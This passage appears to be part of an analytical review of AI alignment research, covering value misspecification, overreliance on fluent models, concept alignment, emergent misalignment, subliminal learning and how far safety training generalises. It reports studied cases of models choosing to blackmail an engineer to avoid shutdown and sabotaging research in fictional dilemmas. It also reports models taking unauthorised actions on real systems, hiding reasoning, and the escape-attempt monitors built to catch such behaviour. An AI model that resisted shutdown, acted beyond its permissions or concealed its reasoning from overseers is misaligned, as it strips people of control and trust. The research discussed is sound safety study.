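Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4's ability to judge outcomes counted against part of the older fear about AI. As he reads Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleagues, they had expected it to be very hard to produce a function that judges outcomes roughly as people would. GPT-4 came close to being such a function. Users could ask it, for example, whether it was acceptable to blow up a building to get somebody out, and developers could inspect its judgements and use them to train other systems. Barnett explicitly does not accuse Yudkowsky and his colleagues of predicting that an advanced AI would fail to understand human values.

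Yudkowsky replied that getting human values into a system's predictions is different from getting them into its preferences, and that he and his colleagues had always been worried about its preferences. In 2024 he added a note to the essay on wishes, explaining that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and that the story is about how complicated a system's wants would have to be.

This reply defends the older position but doesn't fully answer Barnett's point. Barnett means something between the two, a description of human values that developers can keep outside the system and train it towards. Having that description is clearly better than having only the distance from a building's centre.

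How accurate a model's judgment needs to be depends on how people use it. Suppose a model judges actions correctly except for one in a million, which it wrongly rates as excellent. Someone who asks it about a few hundred ordinary choices will probably never see a mistake. But if a powerful system searches a billion possible actions for the one the model rates highest, about a thousand of these mistakes will be at or near the top of the list. Judgment that is accurate enough for conversation may therefore not be accurate enough for a system that searches for the highest rating. Rybin's experiment, in which Astra minimised a formula and produced a network that did badly on new images, is a mild example of the same gap between a score and its purpose.

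Barnett is right that a model with good understanding won't blow up the building through failing to realise that the man wanted his mother alive. The remaining problem is motivation, because a model that knows what the man wants may still do something else if its training has rewarded something else.

The Anthropic cases show why these problems are hard to tell apart. When Claude submitted a form it shouldn't have, it may have failed to recognise that the restriction applied, or it may have represented the restriction correctly and submitted the form anyway. Researchers could ask the same model, in a separate conversation, whether the action is allowed. If it answers yes, the fault is probably in its knowledge.

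A model that breaks a rule may not have done so knowingly, even if it says the action is forbidden when asked. In the potemkin experiments, models could define a concept correctly and then misapply it, so a model might also be able to state a rule without recognising a case of it in the middle of a long task. To check this, researchers could have the model classify the actual situation, with all the surrounding detail, before it acts. If it classifies the action as forbidden and then takes it, the fault is probably in what drives its behaviour rather than in its understanding.

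### Trusting a fluent system too much

The opposite worry is that people will rely on a model because they think it understands more than it does. Mitchell and Krakauer call this tendency the Eliza effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users came to believe it understood them.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper that introduced the phrase, explains why fluent text can mislead readers. People make sense of text by imagining who wrote it, what the writer believes and what the writer is trying to say. They do this automatically, even when the text comes from a language model and there is no such writer. The paper mentions a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The translation read naturally, so the police could not tell from the text that it was wrong. The paper predicted that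 errors would be even harder to notice in longer fluent passages.

This argument would hold even without its premise that models lack meaning. People could also rely too much on a model that understands most things, because readers take fluency as a sign of accuracy and models write just as fluently when they are wrong. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's standard explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence.

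Evidence about the effect of people's beliefs about a model is more mixed than this evidence about style. Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people which mental capacities a language model had, then gave them a task in which they could change their answers after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as feelings, took it less often.

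Reliance on a model seems to go with believing that it can reason, but not with believing that it has an inner life. The study measured people's beliefs without changing them, so it can't show that the beliefs caused the reliance. It also doesn't show that people relied on the model too much, since taking advice from a capable adviser is sensible. A more direct test would give all participants the same advice, some of it wrong, and tell half of them that the system understands the subject and the other half that it predicts text. If the first group accepted more of the wrong advice, the belief itself would be causing harm.

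Figures from real use have a similar limit. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found potential for severe "reality distortion" in roughly one in 1,300, or about 1,150 conversations. This figure doesn't show whether the users believed that Claude understood them, or whether they would have behaved differently without that belief.

Experts can't give the public a simple answer either. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

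### The therapist chatbot

Chen and colleagues describe a case in which disagreement over understanding could decide whether people use a system at all. They imagine four scientists debating whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has found internal states that correspond to the main features of anxiety, Dr A points to excellent test results, Dr E looks at the system's history, and Dr P asks whether it has ever felt anxious. The four might accept all of one another's findings and still reach different conclusions, because each has a different account of what understanding is.

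A health service might have to decide whether to offer the system as a therapist, or as a psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs. Chen and colleagues argue that the decision could depend on what the people responsible think the system understands, so those people could disagree about it even if they agreed on all the facts. Chen and colleagues compare this to disputes over whether an algorithm is fair, in which people reached opposite conclusions because they defined fairness differently, and they think agreeing on a definition would help.

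It may be more useful for the psychiatrist to leave the definition aside. The health service could run a trial comparing patients who see the system with patients who see a human psychiatrist. If the system's patients recover more often and come to harm less often, Dr A has most of what is needed to decide, whatever Dr P thinks.

A trial can miss rare dangers, though. If one patient in 2,000 has a combination of symptoms for which the system would prescribe a dangerous drug, a trial of 1,000 patients would more likely than not include no such patient. Dr M's evidence is useful here, because examining how the system represents symptoms might reveal the problem before a patient is harmed. Dr M can report the problem without taking a position on whether the system understands anxiety.

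The therapist is different, because being understood may be part of what the patient wants. Chen and colleagues mention the "artificial empathy paradox", in which empathy loses its value for people once they realise it came from an AI. A patient who wants to talk to somebody who has been anxious does not get that from a system that has never felt anything, even if the conversations help. Good trial results would not settle whether the health service should offer the system. It would also have to decide whether a therapist's own history and experience matter for this kind of care, and whether it is enough to tell patients plainly what they are talking to.

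### Which decisions need a verdict

Most safety decisions are more like the psychiatrist's case than the therapist's.

| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Whether to restrict a model that can break into networks | How often it succeeds, and under what conditions |
| Whether to block an action or cut off web access | What the model is doing |
| Whether to fix a fault with clearer instructions or with different training | Whether the model recognised that the rule applied |
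| Whether to let a model act unsupervised in new situations | Its record, and how the mechanisms behind it work |
| Whether to offer a chatbot as a therapist | Patients' results, and whether history and experience matter |

The first two require only measurements of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for attempts by a model to escape its testing environment. If it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would be a mistake to delay such a measure until philosophers agree on whether a model can attempt anything.

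The decisions about faults and unsupervised use require more than a record of behaviour, because they depend on why the model acted as it did and what it will do in untested cases. Evaluators have to judge particular abilities and mechanisms, such as whether the model can recognise a forbidden action in the middle of a task. They can make these decisions without settling whether the model's understanding is human-like, since a mechanism can be reliable without being human-like.

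Only the last decision depends on whether the system has human-like understanding. Decisions about other roles in which people want a companion as well as a service, such as caring for someone who is lonely, also depend on it. In those roles, a false belief that the system understands can harm a person even if everything it tells them is correct.

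## Whether safety training teaches meanings or surface patterns

Developers can show a model only a finite number of examples of honest or harmful behaviour, and users will bring it situations that none of the examples covered. The model should handle these situations if it has learned what "honest" means, but it may fail if it has learned only what the honest examples looked like. The model that relied on a question's grammar failed in this way when it answered "France" to a nonsense question about Paris.

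### Concept alignment

Concept alignment means that a model's concepts cover the same cases as people's. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that developers need it before they can try to give a model human values. A model that values honesty will behave honestly only if its concept of honesty covers the right actions.

Suppose developers train a model to answer a car dealer's customers, and rate each reply as honest or dishonest. A customer asks whether a car has ever been in an accident. The car crashed in 2023.

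| Reply | "Honest" means that every statement is true | "Honest" means not trying to mislead | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, in 2023." | Honest | Honest | Yes |
| "No, never." | Dishonest | Dishonest | Yes |
| "It passed its inspection last week." | Honest | Dishonest | No |

Both concepts fit every rating, so the ratings don't favor either one. The two concepts differ on the third reply, which is true but encourages the customer to believe that the car has never crashed.

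More examples help, but they cannot rule out every wrong concept. If ten yes-or-no features describe a situation, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible situations, and a concept can include or exclude each one. After developers label 1,000 of them, 24 remain, and 2²⁴ concepts, or about 16.8 million, still fit all the labels. Learners favour some kinds of concept over others, so whether a model learns the human concept depends on whether it favours the same kinds as people do.

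A mismatch in concepts can also mislead a system that infers people's values from their choices, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that ignoring such mismatches leads to systematic errors about values. For example, a hiker might make long detours around a harmless plant because she can't tell it from poison ivy. A system that can tell them apart, and assumes that she can too, might conclude that she enjoys longer walks. Watching more detours would only make it more confident. Rane and colleagues propose inferring a person's concepts and values together.

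Agreement with people is an imperfect test of whether a model understands a word such as "harm", because people disagree about difficult cases and the majority can be wrong. Many people once saw no harm in smoking near children. They understood the word "harm" but were mistaken about the effects of smoke. So when a model disagrees with most people about a case, it may have a different concept of harm, or it may have the same concept and better information.

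### Whether capable learners find human concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth developed, predicts that many kinds of capable learner will arrive at roughly the concepts people use. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, are enough to predict most of its effects on its surroundings. Any learner with limited memory therefore has a reason to represent temperature. The hypothesis extends this idea to everyday concepts such as trees and cars. If honesty is also a natural abstraction, a model may already have the concept after pretraining, and a few examples might be enough to link it to the model's behaviour.

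The contrary worry is that a system's concepts may not match ours. A system that predicts the economy far better than people do might categorize actions in ways that no human language has words for, and it might have no concept that exactly matches "harm".

Evidence that language and vision models converge gives the hypothesis some support, but the models agree mainly about broad categories, and safety often depends on borderline cases. Moral concepts also seem less likely than temperature to emerge from physics alone, because they depend on what people care about. Training on text still favors learning them, because people write about honesty and harm all the time, and a model that has these concepts can predict that writing better.

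Even if a model has the concept of honesty, feedback may reward a similar concept, "what a rater would call honest". The two differ only on the lies that raters miss. The second concept may be just as natural as the first, so the problem would remain even if models converged on natural concepts.

### Training on reasons, stories and cases like the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of teaching good behaviour at Anthropic. The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often they chose the unethical option in fictional dilemmas. In one, for example, an AI agent could blackmail an engineer to stop him from shutting it down. The table gives averages over three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

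| Additional training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in dilemmas very similar to the test had little effect, which suggests that the model did not learn the general lesson from them. Training on examples where the model only advises a person facing a dilemma worked much better, although these look less like the test, where the model faces the dilemma itself and can act.

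The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve behaviour there. This is a serious drawback, because a model trained that way no longer fails the test, which would have been a warning, but still has most of the misbehaviour.

To make the training data, Claude drafted advice and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, the trained model still chose unethically 19% of the time. Kutasov and colleagues think the rewritten answers worked better because they explained the reasons for good behaviour. But rewriting could also have changed the answers' length, tone and vocabulary. A useful control would be to train on equally long and fluent answers that recommend the same actions for irrelevant reasons.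 If those worked just as well, the content of the reasons would not explain the improvement.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

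OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. OpenAI trained models on documents designed to make them behave either better or worse. The documents meant to worsen behavior did so on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the models learned to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on the two kinds of document scored similarly. Anthropic used different documents and models. Its later training also targeted harmlessness, which may have helped preserve the effect of its documents.

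Some of Anthropic's results suggest that its models had also learned surface patterns. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one dilemma when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety training improved behaviour on the dilemmas, although the model never needed those tools during training. If a model acted on a general concept of wrongdoing, its behaviour should not depend much on the AI's name or on whether its training included descriptions of tools it didn't need.

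### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

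The effect looks like generalisation by meaning, because insecure code and calls for violence share almost no words but are both harmful. The controls strengthen this interpretation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues used secure code, or insecure code framed as educational, so flawed code alone was not enough to cause it. The model seems to have responded to the difference between helping a student by showing them a security flaw and slipping the same flaw into somebody's program.

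Domingues and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation. In the first, training strengthens a malicious persona that the model already contained. Researchers have found support for this in features inside models that increase or reduce the misbehaviour. The second explanation is based on the intent or context that the examples imply, and the third on properties of the training process. Supporters of each have relied on different models and data, so it isn't yet clear which is right.

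Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation. They ran the original model, before any harmful training, on 822 questions from real users and on the prompts from the harmful training data. For each question they calculated

distance = 1 − cos(a, c)

where a is the question's activation vector, c is the average vector of the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. They then trained the model on the harmful data and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. Questions closer to the training data produced worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. For the original models it was only −0.07.

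Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations before the harmful training could predict which questions would produce misaligned answers afterwards. But neither result shows that models generalise by surface patterns. Activations carry information about meaning as well as wording, so two questions can have similar activations because they are about similar things.

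Li and colleagues tested the effect of format more directly by rewriting training examples while keeping their content. For instance, they turned bad medical advice about donating blood into a computer function that returned the same advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. This is good evidence that more than the content of the advice matters, though the change may also have affected what the examples meant, because nobody in the function example has asked for help with their health.

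They also looked for a shared direction of misalignment in the activations. The directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in one model. For medical advice and insecure code, it was −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. These results are evidence against a single evil persona behind all the cases, but they are consistent with several personas, or with one that different models represent differently.

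Domingues and colleagues found large differences between models as well. They trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour on subjects outside each dataset. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, their score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

For example, if the rate rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the score is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, because the rise covers half the distance to the worst possible rate of 1. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, though the training method may have changed less of the Qwen model. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored near zero, so further training alone does not explain the effect.

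The models in this study did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' most striking result. After training on insecure code, the eight models had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, although discrimination did increase. Different datasets also produced different mixtures of misbehaviour. If each dataset had taught the model a general concept of being evil, the mixtures should have been more alike.

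*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the responses in the training data largely explained why a few examples of good behaviour seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. When the researchers removed the difference in length and kept the meaning the same, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Emergent misalignment is mixed evidence that models generalise by meaning. The educational-code control is hard to explain if only the flaws in the code matter, but format and length can strongly affect the result.

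### Traits passed through unrelated data

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model could acquire a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything besides numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

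This looks like the opposite of generalisation by meaning, since nobody could learn about cats by reading the numbers. A follow-up found that the transfer depends on places where the teacher and student would write different digits. The effect disappeared when training left these places out. The student seems to have become more like the teacher in general while learning to match its digits.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile. LoRA keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small adjustment that is added to them. The adjustment's rank controls how complex it can be. Traits transferred best at intermediate ranks, and the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had found more consistent effects through OpenAI's training service, but OpenAI does not publish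 its method, so the LoRA explanation may not cover those results.

The effect also depended on context. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The training used an opening instruction that began "You are Qwen". When tested with the same instruction, the best version mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about its favourite animal, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instruction, it did so in 12.9%. A developer who tested the model only without the instruction could easily miss the trait.

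Similar problems arise in more realistic training. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers and try to filter out the bad ones. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied why this filtering often works badly for Google's Gemini. The unwanted behaviours included confusion about dates and blackmail in a fictional scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these behaviours, but dropping the prompts did not.

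Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the data passed the behaviours to the new model. It may have been subliminal learning, or the model may have learned from the content of mild examples that the filters missed. Either way, a model may still learn something harmful from training examples that have been checked and look harmless.

### How far alignment training carries over

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

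This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on cases like the test generalised badly. Their better methods generalised to tests that looked quite different from the training cases, but they tried these methods mostly on older models and on a limited range of tests.

Later events support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, yet newer Claude models have taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic attributes the incidents it reported in July 2026, and one at the AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' "motivated reasoning" and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents show that good results on the fictional dilemmas did not guarantee good behaviour in cybersecurity tests.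 They don't show that the training was useless, because nobody knows how often the models would have misbehaved without it.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. In this study, AI agents designed training to correct ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. All ten problems already had public tests, so the results are weaker evidence about problems that nobody has learned to measure.

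### Telling three readings apart

These experiments suggest three possible results of safety training. A model may learn a concept such as honesty and act on it. It may instead learn a narrow pattern, such as refusing requests that resemble those it was trained to refuse. Or it may have a concept like honesty but not act on it.

The success of the advice data is the best evidence that safety training teaches meanings, because the model applied what it had learned to a very different kind of situation. The effects of names and unused tools favour the view that it teaches surface patterns.

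There is also some direct evidence for the third. In one of Anthropic's dilemmas, a model wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" and then chose to do it. It recognised the relevant concept, at least in its written reasoning, but it also called the action "an ethical gray area", so it may not have fully recognised that blackmail was wrong.

A model probably learns what blackmail is in pretraining, before safety training, so its ability to classify an action correctly does not distinguish the second reading from the third. Safety training might have taught it only to avoid blackmail in familiar settings. Researchers could separate the readings by varying how familiar a case looks and how much the model has to gain from misbehaving.

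Take the model that answers a car dealer's customers, and suppose that its training included misleading but true replies as well as lies. Researchers could test it on new cases, some of them as a sales agent that writes contracts and has a target to meet. The three readings predict different patterns:

| Test case | Learned the concept and acts on it | Learned a narrow pattern | Has the concept but isn't governed by it |
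|---|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar, little to gain from misleading | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Looks unfamiliar, little to gain | Honest | Often misleading | Honest |
| Looks familiar, much to gain | Honest | Honest | Often misleading |
| Looks like dishonesty but is harmless, such as writing a crooked dealer's lines for a play | Helps | Often refuses | Helps |

To check whether a failure comes from the model's concept of honesty, the researchers should also have the model classify each reply before sending it. They should then compare its classifications with those of several people, who will disagree about some cases.

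Written reasoning alone would be weak evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model might recognise that a reply is misleading and never mention it. Researchers could train a probe to detect this recognition in the model's activations and test it on new kinds of cases. They could then alter the activations so that an honest reply registers as misleading. This should change how the model classifies the reply if it has the concept, and should also change which reply it chooses if it acts on the concept. As a control, they could make an equally large change in a random direction, which should affect neither the classification nor the choice.

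A real model may show a mixture of these patterns. It might be honest in unfamiliar conversations but not when it has a sales target, or honest with a sales target only while it goes by the name Claude. The results would help developers decide what to change. They should make the training more varied if the model fails in unfamiliar settings, and examine more closely what the rest of the training rewards if it fails when it has an incentive to be dishonest.
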